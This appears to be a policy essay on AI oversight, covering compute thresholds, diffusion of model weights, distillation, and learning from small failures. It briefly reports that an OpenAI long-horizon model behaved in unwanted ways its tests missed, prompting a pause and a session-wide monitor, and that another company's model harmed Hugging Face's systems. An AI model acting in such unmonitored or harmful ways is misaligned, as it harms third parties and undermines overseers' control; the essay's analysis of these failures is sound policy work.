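A regulator needs a control point, a place in the supply chain where it can inspect, license or stop a technology. For AI, the most obvious one is the data centre. Like a power station, it stays in one place, needs a large grid connection and depends on equipment from a few suppliers.

Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Training a model with 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts, roughly as much power as 37,000 American homes use. The local utility would know about it. But if the compute needed to reach the same ability falls threefold a year, the project would soon be much harder to notice, even without better chips.

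| Years later | Calculations needed | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400 | 0.6 megawatts |

After a little over two years, training a model of this ability would take fewer than 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. After four years, the chips needed would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

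Something like this has already happened. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, released with open weights in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 was trained with about a quarter as much compute, which puts it under the EU's threshold, but it scored 148 on the index against GPT-4's 126. The estimates are uncertain, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as risky on other grounds, but a fixed compute threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability.

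Better algorithms also help whoever has the most compute, so the strongest models should keep coming from very large data centres. A government that watches those sites will know where to look for dangerous new abilities and might be able to stop a training run, but it can't keep last year's abilities scarce that way.

Compute also limits how much anyone can do with a copied model. Epoch AI fitted 870 simultaneous users onto a rack of 72 chips. If each agent needed as much capacity as one of those users, 10,000 agents would need about 12 racks, which would rent for some $9,000 an hour. A cloud company could ask a customer renting that much to identify themselves. But chips are easier to move and hide than generators, and someone who needs only one agent could run a small open model at home. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models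 from no more than a year earlier.

The weights are much harder to control than the chips. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes, so it can be downloaded in just over an hour on a one-gigabit connection. The encryption program PGP, which American export rules restricted in the 1990s, is a closer precedent than the power station. In 1995 MIT Press published its source code as a book, which people could legally send abroad, scan and turn back into software. The government relaxed most of those rules within five years.

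A competitor can copy a stronger model without its weights by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI looks for customers who appear to be doing this and may catch some of them, but it has to tell them apart from ordinary heavy users.

Regulators can therefore use methods from electricity regulation to oversee AI training and large-scale use. But once a developer has published a model's weights, regulators are in much the same position as a government trying to withdraw a book.

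### Learning from small failures

The main argument for being relaxed about slow adoption is that it gives people time to make mistakes while the mistakes are small. Fire insurers wrote their first wiring rules after about two dozen fires in New England mills, when hardly any homes had electricity. If every house had already been wired, insurers would have learned the same lessons only after far more damage.

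AI companies can learn this way too. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. It then let a limited number of staff use the model again. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier problem cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

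But this argument assumes that harm grows with the number of users, as it did with wiring. A fire in a badly wired mill didn't endanger a town a hundred miles away, but an AI agent can harm people who have never used AI, and another company's model harmed Hugging Face's systems. AI's 6.3% share of American working hours is a poor measure of this kind of risk, because a single laboratory or criminal group can run thousands of agents without noticeably changing the figure. Slow average adoption may even make legislators complacent while the heaviest users rapidly expand their use.

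Organisations are also slow to adopt defences. Suppose a hospital needs 15 months to install an AI system that finds weaknesses in its software, because of security reviews, contracts and training. If open models match that system's hacking skills seven months into the installation, criminals will have those skills eight months before the hospital has its defence. Criminals don't need anyone's approval, so they are likely to adopt AI sooner than hospitals. Installing it faster would make the hospital's patients safer, provided the system worked.

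Some defences don't depend on each user adopting AI. A browser maker can use AI to find flaws in its own code and send the repairs to everyone automatically. This doesn't work for the older software that many hospitals run, some of which no longer has a supplier to repair it.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments match the timing of their decisions to the kind of evidence available. Governments can adjust policies for displaced workers as the labour market changes, which should take years if AI follows electricity's path. But they have to base security measures on what models can do, whether or not many firms use them, and annual assessments would be too slow if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. Sarma and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on which developments would require a change of plan, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating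 more than half of AI research.
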